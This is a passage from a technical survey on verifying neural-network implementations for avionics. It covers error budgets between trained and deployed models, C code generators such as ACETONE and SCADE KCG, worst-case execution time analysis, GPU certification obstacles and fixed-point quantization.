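| SL3: execution on given hardware | Registers, arithmetic units, rounding mode and the compiler's choices | Control over compiler and processor, and fresh analysis when either changes |

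Valot and colleagues do not estimate how much work each level takes, so the last column is partly inferred from what engineers would have to do. For the braking neuron, SL0 is the formula. SL1 also specifies that all values are 32-bit floating-point numbers, and SL2 adds that the program starts from the bias, then adds the speed term before the gap term.

SL3 settles details that the source code doesn't show. Many processors have a fused multiply-add instruction, which calculates x × y + z and rounds once at the end, whereas separate instructions round after the multiplication and again after the addition. On a decimal machine that keeps three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 is 5.6088, which rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. The fused instruction subtracts before it rounds and returns 0.0088. The compiler may use either method. Some processors also keep extra digits while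 a value is in a register and lose them when the compiled code moves the value to memory. A C programmer can use the keyword `volatile` to force every intermediate value into memory, which makes the rounding predictable but generally slows the program.

Bit-exact equality, where the deployed model returns the same bits as the trained one for the same inputs, is the upper end of SL3. Every test result on those inputs then carries over without further argument. Engineers have to reproduce the arithmetic of a training framework that runs on a large server, an environment that Valot and colleagues consider a poor fit for a small embedded processor. They report that an earlier project considered bit-exact replication of a collision-avoidance network and found it laborious because so many components affect the result. Short of bit-exact equality, developers can choose how much of the arithmetic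 to specify. Specifying more of it reduces the difference between the models, so the trained model doesn't have to exceed its requirements by as much.

### Deriving the error budget

Let f(x) be the correct answer for an input x, f₁(x) the trained model's output and f₂(x) the deployed model's output. Adding and subtracting f₁(x) gives

|f(x) − f₂(x)| = |f(x) − f₁(x) + f₁(x) − f₂(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f₁(x)| + |f₁(x) − f₂(x)|

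The last step is the triangle inequality, which holds because two errors can at worst add up. Now take the largest value of each term over the test inputs. If the trained model's largest error is E₁ and the two models never differ by more than ε, the deployed model's largest error is at most E₁ + ε. A requirement that no error exceed R therefore still holds as long as

ε ≤ R − E₁

The right-hand side is the error budget for this metric. If the trained model only just meets its requirement, the budget is zero, and this argument covers only a deployed model that reproduces the trained model's outputs exactly.

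For any other metric M, Valot and colleagues look for a margin g such that a trained model that beats its requirement by g, together with a deviation of at most ε, guarantees that the deployed model meets the requirement. For the mean absolute error and for the bias, which is the average error with its sign, the margin is simply ε. For the mean squared error they give

g = ε² + 2ε × |bias|

For R², the margin is the same expression divided by the variance of the correct answers. R² measures how much of the variation in the correct answers the model's predictions account for, and a perfect model scores 1. Classification has no such formula, so engineers shift the scores for each class by various values of ε, count how many answers are still right, and find the largest shift that keeps accuracy above the requirement. For object detection, they move the corners of each predicted box by ε in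 the least favourable direction.

The formula for the mean squared error gives too small a margin. Suppose the trained model has an error of +0.05 on one test input and −0.05 on another. Its bias is zero, so for an ε of 0.01 the formula gives a margin of 0.0001. But if the deployed model deviates by +0.01 on the first input and −0.01 on the second, the errors grow to +0.06 and −0.06, and the mean squared error rises from 0.0025 to 0.0036. This rise of 0.0011 is eleven times the margin. The formula fails because positive and negative errors cancel in the bias, even when the deviations make both errors larger. A safe formula needs the mean absolute error in place of the bias, which gives a margin of 0.0011 in this example, equal to the rise. The same correction applies to R².

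The budget lets the two teams divide the work, whichever formula is used. The team that trained the model checks it against correct answers, with the margin included. The software team receives the model description with a value for ε and compares outputs, without needing the correct answers or the metrics.

### The helicopter weight estimator

Valot and colleagues tried the method on a network that estimates the weight of a helicopter in flight. The network takes 20 input values at each of 16 points in time, passes them through three recurrent layers and one ordinary layer, and returns a single number. On 4,288 test samples, the trained model's largest error was 0.55 against a limit of 1.0, so this metric alone would permit the deployed model to deviate from it by about 0.44. The R² requirement was much stricter. The trained model scored 0.841 and the designer required at least 0.83, which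 permitted a deviation of only 0.008. Since the deployed model has to satisfy every metric, 0.008 became the limit for each sample.

| Arithmetic | Platform | Largest deviation from the trained model | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | Server | 0.0000006 | Yes |
| 32-bit floating point | Server | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 32-bit floating point, generated C code | Embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
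| 16-bit integers | Server | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | Server | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | Server | 0.003 | Yes |
| 12-bit integers | Server | 0.02 | No |
| bfloat16 | Server | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | Server | 0.03 | No |

The generated C code deviated by less than a ten-thousandth of the permitted amount. Even the more precise 64-bit arithmetic deviated by 0.0000006, probably because the trained model's own 32-bit outputs contain rounding errors. The two 16-bit floating-point formats gave very different results because bfloat16, a 32-bit number with its last 16 bits cut off, keeps fewer significant digits than the other.

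If the formula uses the mean absolute error of 0.053 instead of the bias of −0.017, the published figures give a limit of about 0.003. The generated code and the 14-bit integers still pass clearly, but ordinary 16-bit floating point becomes borderline. The flaw therefore matters a good deal to a developer who wants to use as few bits as possible, but hardly at all if the implementation keeps the trained model's number format.

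The embedded test was also fairly easy. Valot and colleagues switched off compiler optimisation, which removes many of the choices that SL3 has to settle, and they tried the low-precision formats only on the server. To get C code from the trained model, they rebuilt the network by hand in SCADE, a design tool with its own code generator, because none of the open-source generators they considered could handle the recurrent layers. They report that exported ONNX files always needed adjusting to suit the generators. Each of these steps could alter the network, and converters have bugs, but the final test compared the trained model with the running program, so it covered the whole chain for the inputs tested.

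The second network, a feed-forward one that estimates loads on the aircraft, gave similar results. On 2,000 test samples its R² was 0.821, against a required 0.8, and the published limit on deviation was 0.015. C code from two generators again deviated by at most 0.0000007 on the embedded processor. The results table marks bfloat16 and 14-bit integers as failing, although their printed deviations of 0.01 are below the limit. If Valot and colleagues truncated the figures to one digit instead of rounding, the true deviations could be above 0.015. The verdicts are probably right either way. The network's bias is only −0.0003, so the second term of the published formula has almost no effect. Replacing the bias with the mean absolute error of 0.033 lowers the limit to between 0.003 and 0.004. Both formats exceed that, while 16-bit floating point and 16-bit integers, at 0.002 each, still pass.

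### What the definition lets through

Valot and colleagues define a deployed model as preserving the semantics if it implements the model description and still meets every metric that the trained model met on the test data. Most of those metrics are averages. Suppose a braking network has to be right in 99% of test approaches, and the trained model is right in 9,950 out of 10,000. The deployed model could get 50 more approaches wrong and still satisfy the definition. The definition doesn't restrict which 50, so they could all be approaches to a pedestrian at night.

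For numerical outputs the procedure is stricter than the definition, because it limits the deviation at every test input. Small deviations can still matter near a threshold. If the braking neuron's sum is 0.002 and the deployed version is off by −0.003, the car brakes about a centimetre later, which is harmless. But in a network that chooses between "runway clear" and "runway occupied", a small error can be harmful, because a permitted deviation can reverse the order of the two scores if they are less than 2ε apart.

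The deployed model can also be less stable than the trained model. If sensor noise moves the trained model's output by at most s, it can move the deployed model's output by up to s + 2ε, because the deployed model's outputs before and after the disturbance can each be off by up to ε. This bound assumes that the ε limit holds for the disturbed input, which may not be in the test set.

The more serious weakness is that the comparisons don't cover inputs outside the test set. In the example of the 8-bit gap, if no test approach started more than 127 metres away, every comparison could succeed and the car would still brake on a clear road. Requiring bit-exact equality would not necessarily prevent this, because Valot and colleagues define that equality over the test data too.

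They acknowledge the problem, but for simplicity they compared outputs on the test set and left a sound proof that the limit holds for every input to future research. In the meantime, they suggest that the model description could state a maximum probability of exceeding ε, which might require a separate way of sampling the possible inputs. They also note that EASA's objective IMP-08 confines verification to the test data set, which in their view "might not be sufficient nor appropriate for implementation verification".

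Engineers could easily compare the models on more samples, because the comparison needs no correct answers. They could run both models on unlabelled recordings or artificial inputs. If the 4,288 samples were independent draws from the conditions the helicopter will meet, finding no excessive deviation among them would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 1,400 inputs exceed the limit. Samples from the same flight probably resemble one another, so the evidence may be weaker than that. To show a rate below one in a million, engineers would need about three million independent samples. Running that many is feasible for a small network on a server but slower on the embedded processor, where the comparison matters most. Random sampling over all plausible gaps would soon expose the 8-bit overflow, which affects every gap above 127 metres. However, it could easily miss the stray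 branch at exactly 30 metres, even with three million samples.

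## Generated source code and its worst-case execution time

Engineers who want to certify a network tend to translate it into plain C instead of using a general-purpose runtime, which chooses what to execute as it runs. If the source code is short and regular enough to read, a reviewer can find a stray branch that random sampling might miss. Plain C also helps with timing. A brake command that arrives half a second late is wrong even if the arithmetic is accurate, and an analyst can rule out such delays only if the program's possible paths are known.

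### From a trained network to C

One such generator, ACETONE, comes from ONERA, Airbus and the University of Toulouse. De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (*ACETONE*, 2022) built it to generate C code from feed-forward networks with frozen weights. The code is meant to reproduce the trained model's outputs and have a WCET that an analysis tool can compute. According to Pagetti (*CertifAI*, 2023), the group also contributes to the implementation section of the draft aviation standard. Its view of acceptable code may well influence what applicants eventually have to produce.

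Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, describe how the tool works:

1. A parser reads the model description, which can be an ONNX file, a Keras file or one of two simpler formats, and creates one software object per layer. The object records what the layer computes and which other layers supply its inputs.
2. A scheduler sorts the layers so that each comes after the layers it depends on.
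3. A generator goes down the sorted list and fills in a C template for each layer. It writes the results one after another into a single inference function, with a few lines in between that copy the output of one layer to the input of the next.

An engineer then compiles the function, runs it on test inputs and compares the outputs with those from Keras. The scripts in ONERA's *ACETONE* repository do this with 1,000 inputs for LeNet-5 and for an aircraft collision-avoidance network.

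In a dense layer, every neuron receives every input. An illustrative template for one with 128 inputs and 128 neurons could produce this:

```c
#define N_IN  128u
#define N_OUT 128u

/* Layer 7 of the model description: dense, ReLU */
static void dense_7(const float32_t in[N_IN], float32_t out[N_OUT])
{
    for (uint32_t i = 0u; i < N_OUT; i++) {
        float32_t sum = bias_7[i];
        for (uint32_t j = 0u; j < N_IN; j++) {
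            sum += weights_7[i][j] * in[j];
        }
        out[i] = (sum > 0.0f) ? sum : 0.0f;
    }
}
```

The generator copies the constant arrays `bias_7` and `weights_7` from the model description. A reviewer can trace the function to layer 7 and check the sizes, the formula and the activation function. For another dense layer, the generator would produce the same lines with a different layer number and sizes, so reviewers do most of their work once, on the template.

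Many safety-critical projects also require C code to follow MISRA C, a set of rules that began in the British car industry. The rules ban or restrict parts of the language that often lead to mistakes or make a program hard to analyse. The fragment follows several of the most relevant rules, numbered here as in the 2012 edition.

| MISRA C rule | Why the fragment complies |
|---|---|
| 17.2: no recursion | The function calls no other function |
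| 21.3: no use of the standard memory allocation functions | The compiler reserves every array in advance |
| 18.8: no arrays whose length varies at run time | Both sizes are constants |
| 14.1 and 14.2: no floating-point loop counters; `for` loops in a standard form | Both counters are integers, and only the loop header changes them |
| 15.6: braces around every loop body | Both loops have them |
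| 18.1: no pointer arithmetic beyond the end of an array | Both counters stop at 127, as long as the caller passes arrays of the right size |

The condition in the last row is necessary because C ignores the 128 in a parameter such as `in[N_IN]` and passes only an address, so the generator has to get the sizes right everywhere. The C function for the braking neuron computes the correct sum but breaks rule 15.6 because its loop has no braces.

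Code can also follow every rule in the table and still compute the wrong result. If the template had `weights_7[j][i]` instead of `weights_7[i][j]`, both indices would stay within the array, but the layer would multiply its inputs by the wrong weights. Comparing outputs with the trained model would expose the error at once. Coding rules mainly make code predictable and easy to review, which is why vendors advertise compliance with them. dSPACE promises that its *Neural Net Coder*, a commercial product that translates ONNX files, generates MISRA-compliant C with static memory and predictable run-time behaviour.

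### Trusting the generator instead of its output

A developer can verify generated code as if a programmer had written it, or can qualify the generator and skip some of that checking. DO-330, the companion to DO-178C for software tools, explains how to qualify a tool. Its tool qualification levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. When a tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, the tool's level depends on the software's level: TQL-1 for Level A, TQL-2 for Level B, TQL-3 for Level C and TQL-4 for Level D.

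SCADE, the design tool that Valot and colleagues used for their helicopter network, has a code generator called KCG that is qualified at TQL-1. *AI Implementation based on compiling neural networks from SCADE language* (Najork, 2021) describes how Ansys, SCADE's vendor, proposes to use KCG for neural networks. In SCADE's language, the size of an array is part of its type, so if an engineer connects a layer with 64 outputs to one that expects 128 inputs, SCADE rejects the model before generating any C. The language also guarantees bounded time and memory. Ansys wrote a library of standard layers in this language and built LeNet-5 from them. Because KCG is qualified, developers can use the generated C without verifying that it implements the SCADE model.

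That credit covers only the faithful translation of whatever weights the model contains. Najork's main example is a network that steers a vertical take-off aircraft between waypoints. After the first round of training, the network had not learned to command roll or yaw properly and ignored the measured yaw angle. KCG would have translated this network as faithfully as the corrected one, with the same qualification documents. The engineers saw the fault by checking which observations influenced each command. In simulated scenarios after retraining, the aircraft never came below 49 metres, and the safety limit was 20 metres.

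KCG's qualification also covers only the generation of C code from the SCADE model. It doesn't cover the importer that first converts the trained network into that model, or the compiler that later turns the C into machine code, so the trained and deployed outputs must still be compared. Najork adds that the aviation supplement on model-based development requires some properties, including numerical accuracy, to be tested on the target, and warns that networks may be very sensitive to numerical differences.

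Qualifying the code generator probably saves less work for a network than for conventional control software. A large flight control model has many different blocks, and checking the C for each one takes a lot of work. A network repeats a few templates, and the rest is weights, which a program can compare with the model description. The draft aviation standard also stops at Level C, where TQL-3 would be enough, so no network under that standard currently needs TQL-1.

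Several open-source tools generate C code from neural networks. Keras2c translates Keras models, microTVM is a version of the TVM compiler for small devices, and onnx2c turns an ONNX file into a single C file for microcontrollers, with all its buffers allocated at compile time. ONERA also distributes ACETONE as open-source software. Unless somebody qualifies the generator, a developer using it for airborne software has to verify the generated C, which makes readable output much more important.

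### Why the weights hardly affect the timing

A static analysis tool computes a WCET without running the program. It reconstructs the possible paths through the compiled code, bounds how often each loop can run, and uses a model of the processor to find the slowest path. The method needs fixed loop limits and a processor with predictable instruction times. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020), one of the first attempts to apply it to neural networks, noted that the timing of network-based controllers had received little attention. It translated Keras models into C for a processor designed for timing analysis. *A Compositional Approach Using Keras for Neural Networks in Real-Time Systems* extended the idea to several interacting networks and reported bounds that averaged 64% below those of an earlier method.

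Dense layers suit this analysis well. The multiplication in `dense_7` runs 128 × 128 = 16,384 times whatever the input. Suppose each pass through the inner loop takes 10 cycles, and ReLU takes 3 cycles longer for a negative sum than for a positive one. The inner loops then take 163,840 cycles, and the input can change the total by at most 128 × 3 = 384 cycles, or about 0.2%. Convolutions and pooling also have fixed loops. Execution time can vary more for functions such as tanh if their library code takes different paths for different values, and some processors slow down on numbers very close to zero. In both cases, an analyst can assume the slowest case for each operation.

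The bound is therefore the same whether a neuron's first weight is 0.5 or 0.25. Timing fits the separation thesis better than any other evidence about inference code, because a team could retrain a network without repeating the timing analysis, as long as the architecture, the compiled instructions and the memory layout stayed the same.

This independence ends where the program's work depends on the network's output. An object detector typically produces many overlapping boxes for each object. Non-maximum suppression then compares the boxes in pairs and discards those that overlap a higher-scoring one. It makes up to 4,950 comparisons for 100 candidate boxes and up to 499,500 for 1,000. The number of candidates depends on the image and the weights, so a badly trained detector that reports obstacles everywhere could also miss its deadline. A designer can restore the bound by keeping only the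 100 highest-scoring candidates, for example, but this limit may discard the detection of a real pedestrian in a crowded scene, so it has to be validated as part of the learned function.

Networks that stop early cause a different problem, because they can reduce the average execution time while increasing the worst case. Casini and Buttazzo (2023) introduce research on classifiers that can answer "I don't know" and pass the input to another classifier, to minimise the expected time to a successful answer. Suppose three such classifiers take 10, 30 and 100 milliseconds. If most images are easy, the average may be under 20 milliseconds, but the worst case is 140, when all three run. Running only the slowest classifier would reduce the worst case to 100.

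### Making the code fast enough

The first version of ACETONE generated slow code for convolutions. In a convolution, the program slides a small window of weights over an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The obvious implementation has six nested loops. A common alternative copies the pixels under each window position into a column of a large matrix, so that one matrix multiplication computes all the sums. The multiplication is easier to speed up, but this method needs more memory. The first layer of LeNet-5 slides a 5 × 5 window to 784 positions on a 32 × 32 image, so 1,024 pixels become a matrix of 19,600 values. ACETONE offers both methods, along with a variant of the second that stores the pixels' addresses instead of copying the pixels.

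In *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems*, De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and colleagues (2023) tested the generator on collision-avoidance networks, LeNet, AlexNet and an audio network, using an Arm Cortex-A15 processor. Matrix multiplication cut the measured time by 50% on average. A further version, which divides the matrices into blocks and uses vector instructions to handle several numbers at once, cut it by 98%. They compared the generator with Keras2c and microTVM on output accuracy, timing and memory layout, and judged it competitive with the state of the art.

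These savings are relative to C code that runs slowly because the group compiles it without optimisation, so that a reviewer can trace the machine code back to the source. To use the vector instructions efficiently, the programmers wrote those parts in assembly language. MISRA C permits this only if the assembly code is isolated from the rest, and few reviewers will find it as easy to read as `dense_7`. The fastest version therefore loses some of the readability that justified using plain C.

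Caches also make worst-case execution time difficult to bound. A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. Reading a value from the cache may take a few cycles, but a cache miss, in which the processor has to fetch the value from slower memory, can take far longer. An analyst who cannot tell which reads will miss has to assume that all of them do. In *A predictable SIMD library for GEMM routines*, De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2024) chose a memory layout that makes the misses predictable for matrix multiplication on a single Cortex-A15 core.

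The fastest cache on that processor has 256 sets, each holding two blocks of 64 bytes, and a block's address determines its set. A matrix row of 1,024 single-precision numbers occupies 64 blocks. A program reading down a column therefore moves 64 sets with each row and returns to the first set after four rows. All the blocks it needs fall into four sets, which can hold only eight blocks in total. If the programmer adds one unused block to each row, the step becomes 65 sets. Because 65 and 256 have no common factor greater than 1, 256 successive rows fall into 256 different sets, and none displaces another. One of the published rules is therefore to pad each row to an odd number of blocks.

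With such rules, simple formulas overestimated cache misses by at most 0.03% in the routines that rearrange the matrices. In the multiplication, they overestimated misses by 5% on average and by up to 13% for some small blocks. The layout reduced misses by as much as 60% in one routine, and execution slowed by only 2.54% on average. However, the formulas cover only the first of two caches. The researchers left the second, which replaces blocks at random, to future work. They also left out the static WCET analysis that would use the results.

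### Bounds and measurements

The true worst-case execution time is at least the longest time observed in tests and, if the processor model is correct, below the static bound. Both numbers together therefore give a range for the worst case when they are for the same program on the same processor. Most published ACETONE results do not include such a pair.

Early static bounds were very loose. *Automatic predictable C code generation of machine learning models for avionics systems* (De Albuquerque Silva) gives bounds of 29 million and 137 million cycles for two collision-avoidance networks, computed with OTAWA, an analysis tool from Toulouse. A small integer-only network has a bound of 91 million cycles. If the seven numbers listed for that network are its layer sizes, it has 27,856 weights, so the bound allows more than 3,000 cycles for each integer multiplication and addition. A designer who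 bought a processor to meet that bound would probably pay for a lot of unused capacity.

Aviation is moving to multi-core processors, and running layers in parallel could shorten the total execution time. In the multi-core version of March 2026, Aït-Aïssa and colleagues treat each layer as a task with a known WCET and look for the schedule that finishes first. Finding the best schedule is hard in general. On random graphs with 50 tasks, an exact solver took nearly an hour on average, while a faster method that copies some tasks onto several cores came close to the optimum.

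They tried this on a network modelled on GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier with layers that branch into four parallel paths. OTAWA doesn't support the processor they wanted to use, a Texas Instruments Keystone II with four Cortex-A15 cores, so they computed the bounds for the LPC2138, a much simpler Arm microcontroller, and measured on the Keystone II.

| | One core (cycles) | Four cores (cycles) | Reported saving |
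|---|---|---|---|
| Static bound, LPC2138, whole network | 29.0 billion | 26.8 billion | 8% |
| Static bound, LPC2138, branching part | 4.81 billion | 2.60 billion | 46% |
| Longest measurement, Keystone II, whole network | 2.42 billion | 2.22 billion | 8% |
| Longest measurement, Keystone II, branching part | 0.272 billion | 0.186 billion | 31% |

The bounds are useful only for comparing schedules. The LPC2138 has 32 kilobytes of working memory, far too little for this network, and at its top speed of 60 MHz, 29 billion cycles would take eight minutes. No static bound exists for the Keystone II, the processor that might be used in flight. The ratio of 12 between the upper and lower rows doesn't measure how pessimistic the analysis is, because it compares two very different chips.

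Parallel execution helps so little because two large convolutions before the branches account for 83% of the static bound. In the chosen schedule, all four cores compute both convolutions, which avoids copying the results between cores. The measured saving of 8% also looks too high. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues report a drop of 0.20 billion cycles for the whole network, but their layer times account for less than half of it. The branching part became 0.086 billion cycles faster, under 4% of the total time, and the other layers took almost the same time as before.

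Two measurements illustrate why a measured maximum is weak evidence. In the single-core test, one layer took about 0.5 million cycles in nine of ten runs and 1.02 million in the other. Stopping after nine runs would have left a one in ten chance of missing the slow one. The input layer took 0.98 million cycles on one core and 3.34 million when four cores read the data at once and delayed one another. The researchers left a precise study of this interference out of scope and added a margin to the bounds instead. The margin would have to exceed 240% to cover the input layer, though that layer takes only about 0.15% of the total time.

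The multi-core code also contains waiting loops, which the single-core code lacks. When one core needs another's result, it repeatedly checks a flag in shared memory until the other core changes it, and nothing in the loop limits how long this takes. The analysis bounds the time spent copying data and calculates the waiting time from the schedule, using the slowest core at each synchronization point. If one core overruns its bound, the others wait for it. Otherwise, the multi-core version adds little code, with 24 new variables for four cores.

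### A bound and a measurement on the same processor

In *Time-predictable Deep Noise Suppression on an Edge Device*, Cerioli, Strøm and colleagues generated C code for a neural network and bounded that code's worst-case execution time. Their application, removing background noise for headsets and hearing aids, is not safety-critical, but it has to keep up with speech. They used their generator, NeuralCasting, to translate NSNet2, a Microsoft network with about three million weights, from ONNX to C. The target was Patmos, a processor designed for timing analysis, running at 80 MHz. They computed the bound with Platin, a tool that includes a model of the Patmos caches.

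The bound was 64.4 million cycles and the measured time 28.6 million, a ratio of about 2.25. Most of the gap probably comes from the data cache. Platin could not determine the address of any of the 1.74 million data accesses, so it counted every read as a miss, and data accesses accounted for 36.5 million cycles of the bound. Without those cycles the bound would be 27.8 million, slightly less than the measured time. The addresses in a matrix multiplication follow a simple pattern, as the Toulouse formulas for the Cortex-A15 show, so a tool that used this pattern could presumably produce a bound much closer to the measured time.

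The choice of arithmetic affected speed more than anything else. An earlier version kept floating-point scale factors and took 12.1 billion cycles on an emulator. Replacing these with integers and using lookup tables for the activation functions made the program more than 400 times faster.

Cerioli and colleagues conclude that the analysis guarantees their deadline, but the published figures make this doubtful. A frame with 257 frequency points normally comes from 512 sound samples. With the 50% overlap they describe, a new frame is due every 256 samples, or every 16 milliseconds at 16 kHz, a common sampling rate for speech. If the analysed function handles one frame per call, each call took 357 milliseconds when measured and could take up to 805 milliseconds according to the bound. Patmos would have to be about 50 times faster to guarantee the deadline. The study still shows that a tool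 can automatically bound the execution time of a network this size.

### Graphics processors and other accelerators

Large vision networks need far more computing power. Daedalean requires 2 to 5 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each camera, according to an appendix added in 2024 to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, its joint report with EASA (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024). Four cores running at 1 GHz would reach only 0.128 trillion, even if each completed 16 multiplications and 16 additions in every cycle. The appendix explains why Daedalean prefers not to use the obvious solution, a graphics processing unit (GPU), which has thousands of small processing units.

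Many of the obstacles to certifying GPUs come from a lack of information. AMC 20-152A, EASA's guidance on airborne electronic hardware, expects an applicant who buys a complex chip to obtain its documentation, assess its known defects and verify how software controls it. GPU manufacturers treat most of the information needed for this as a trade secret. Daedalean reports that they rarely publish defect lists, and that they either fix faults in a new driver without announcing it or leave them unfixed. Daedalean partly reverse-engineered one open-source driver but could not get the information to finish the work, even after signing the necessary legal agreements. The chips also run their own code. One AMD design includes about 650 kilobytes of binary microcode that controls power management and scheduling, and nobody outside the company can review it.

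Some of the problems affect timing directly. A GPU changes its voltage and clock speed as its temperature and power supply vary. Manufacturers also sell chips with faulty areas disabled, so data may take different routes in two cards with the same product name. An execution time measured on one card may not hold for its replacement.

AMC 20-193, which was still a proposal when Daedalean did the analysis, covers processors with several cores. It assumes that each program stays on the core where it started, but a GPU assigns work to its units while it runs. Neural network frameworks add to the uncertainty by generating many versions of the same convolution, timing them on the device and keeping the fastest. Developers could make this choice once, before certification, but a human reviewer would probably be unable to read the resulting code.

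The appendix is less negative about the structure of the computation. All the units in a group run the same program on different data, nearly in step, and a network uses only a few such programs. Cima and colleagues therefore think that a good timing model can be built and that this regularity should simplify WCET analysis. They call compliance with AMC 20-193 hard but not infeasible. The main obstacle is that manufacturers have little commercial reason to release the information, since aviation buys very few chips. Daedalean has an interest here, because it has built its own products around a different kind of chip, but its account is consistent with EASA's position that GPUs need their own guidance.

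Researchers are trying to make fast hardware predictable. *Work-in-Progress* (2024) describes a processor with several vector cores, each with its own memory, and a compiler that schedules every transfer to and from main memory in advance. *MultiVic* (2025) presents a configurable multi-core design for predictable inference and evaluates several versions of it. A French project described by ANR aims to extend static analysis with OTAWA to GPUs, with neural networks as a main target. None of this work has yet produced a certified chip that developers can buy, and Aït-Aïssa and colleagues judge that aviation is not ready to install dedicated accelerators.

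Daedalean itself chose the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. It has published a reference design with Intel that combines an ordinary processor with an FPGA, according to Mobility Engineering's *The Future of Avionics*. With an FPGA, the applicant designs the circuit that multiplies and adds, and can document its timing cycle by cycle. But that part of the inference code becomes hardware under DO-254, so following MISRA rules and using a qualified C generator no longer count as evidence for it.

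## Experiments and proofs on fixed-point and quantized networks

Engineers who design their own arithmetic circuit on an FPGA can choose how many bits each number gets, and integer circuits are smaller and faster than floating-point ones, which is a reason to quantize. Outside aviation, Tesla designed its Autopilot Hardware 3.0 to run 8-bit networks, according to *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020). Quantization is awkward for the separation thesis because it changes the weights, which determine the learned function. Yet it looks like a choice of number format, which programmers normally make.

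### Scale, zero point and clipping

To turn a real number x into an integer q, a program divides x by a scale s (the size of one integer step), rounds, adds a zero point p (the integer that stands for zero) and clamps the result to the range that its bit width allows:

q = clamp(round(x / s) + p)

The program recovers an approximation of x by computing s × (q − p), where q is the stored integer, s is the scale and p is the zero point. *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) gives an example with a scale of 0.1, a zero point of 10 and integers from 0 to 255. The number 3.7 becomes 47, which converts back to 3.7. The number 3.75 becomes 48 and comes back as 3.8, an error of 0.05, or half the scale, which is the most that rounding can cause. The number 30 would need the integer 310, so the program clamps it to 255, and it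 comes back as 24.5. This clipping error grows as the input moves further out of range.

A larger scale reduces clipping but makes rounding coarser. *Probabilistic dynamic quantization for memory constrained devices* (2025) distinguishes static from dynamic quantization by how the scale is obtained. In static quantization, engineers estimate the range of each layer's values in advance, usually from sample data. In dynamic quantization, the program computes the range as it runs. Static scales make the code simpler to analyse, but the deployed network's outputs then depend partly on the sample data.

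Fixed-point arithmetic is the special case in which the zero point is 0 and every scale is a power of two, so the program can rescale a number by shifting its bits.

### The braking neuron in 8 bits

The braking neuron has weights of 0.5 and −0.25. Signed 8-bit integers run from −128 to 127, so a scale of 0.5/127, or about 0.0039, turns the first weight into 127. The second becomes −63.5, which rounds to −64. Suppose the program rounds the speed and the gap to whole numbers. At a closing speed of 20 and a gap of 30, it computes

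127 × 20 − 64 × 30 = 2,540 − 1,920 = 620

and 620 × 0.5/127 is 2.44, compared with the exact 2.5. The whole difference comes from rounding the second weight, and the car brakes in either case. At a gap of 39.6 metres, however, the exact sum is 0.1 and the car should brake. The program rounds the gap to 40 and gets 2,540 − 2,560 = −20, so the car waits until the gap is under 39.5 metres.

None of these products fits in 8 bits, so the program needs a wider accumulator, the register that holds the running sum. With an 8-bit accumulator, the result depends on how the hardware handles out-of-range numbers. Saturating arithmetic replaces each one with the nearest value in range, so the products become 127 and −128, the sum is −1, and the car fails to brake. Wrap-around arithmetic drops the higher bits, so the products become −20 and −128, the sum wraps to 108, and the car brakes only by luck.

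*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) gives a register width sufficient to hold a sum of products. The product of two B-bit numbers needs up to 2B bits, and adding k products needs about log₂ k more. With 8-bit arithmetic, a layer with 128 inputs therefore needs 16 + 7 = 23 bits. Programs usually use 32-bit registers, which by this formula can hold the sum of 65,536 such products.

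### Exact sums and bounded errors

Integer addition without overflow gives the same result in any order, which is the strongest safety argument for fixed point. A compiler or a parallel circuit can therefore reorder the sums, and two correct implementations of the same integer network will still agree bit for bit. Floating-point implementations can agree bit for bit only if engineers control every operation, as at level SL3 in the scheme of Valot and colleagues.

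Wrap-around integer addition gives the correct sum in any order, even when a partial sum overflows, as long as the final result fits. In 8 bits, 100 + 100 wraps to −56, and subtracting 120 wraps again to the correct 80. With saturation, 100 + 100 becomes 127, so subtracting 120 gives 7, whereas 100 − 120 + 100 gives 80. Saturation is often safer for a final output, but inside an accumulator it makes the result depend on the order of the additions. A C programmer who relies on wrap-around has to use unsigned integers, because C leaves signed overflow undefined.

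Fixed point also makes errors easy to bound. Suppose every input to a neuron is off by at most ε, every weight by at most δ, and rounding the result and the bias adds at most r. If wⱼ is an exact weight and x̂ⱼ a rounded input, each product is off by wⱼ times the input's error plus x̂ⱼ times the weight's error. Adding up the worst cases gives

error ≤ ε × Σ|wⱼ| + δ × Σ|x̂ⱼ| + r

ReLU cannot increase the difference between two numbers, so the bound also holds after the activation function. For the braking neuron, ε is 0.5 and δ is about 0.002, so at a speed of 20 and a gap of 30 the bound is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.002 × 50, or about 0.47. The actual error was 0.06.

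This error becomes the next layer's ε, so the bound multiplies from layer to layer. If each neuron has 128 weights with an average size of 0.1, the sum of their sizes is 12.8, and five such layers multiply the first error by more than 340,000. In practice many of the errors cancel, but a worst-case bound must hold even if they don't.

### What fixed point has achieved so far

*Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues, 2023) presents Aster, a design tool that uses this kind of bound. A developer supplies the network, the range of each input and the largest acceptable error. Aster then looks for the combination of bit widths that needs the fewest resources while guaranteeing this error for every input in range, and checks that no result overflows. To bound the error, it multiplies the error from one layer by the largest sum of absolute weights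 in the next, then adds the new rounding error. The published worked example mistakenly uses the first layer's 0.35 as the multiplier instead of the second layer's 0.3, which is harmless there because it makes the bound larger.

Lohar and colleagues tried Aster on 18 neural network controllers with 60 to 44,545 parameters. It found a solution for 15 of them with an error limit of 0.001, and for 14 with a limit of 0.00001. One controller steers a simple model of a car and has 500 hidden neurons. Aster took under 50 seconds to assign it widths of 18 to 34 bits, while an earlier general-purpose tool needed more than 2.7 hours. Aster's circuit took 27 clock cycles instead of 178.

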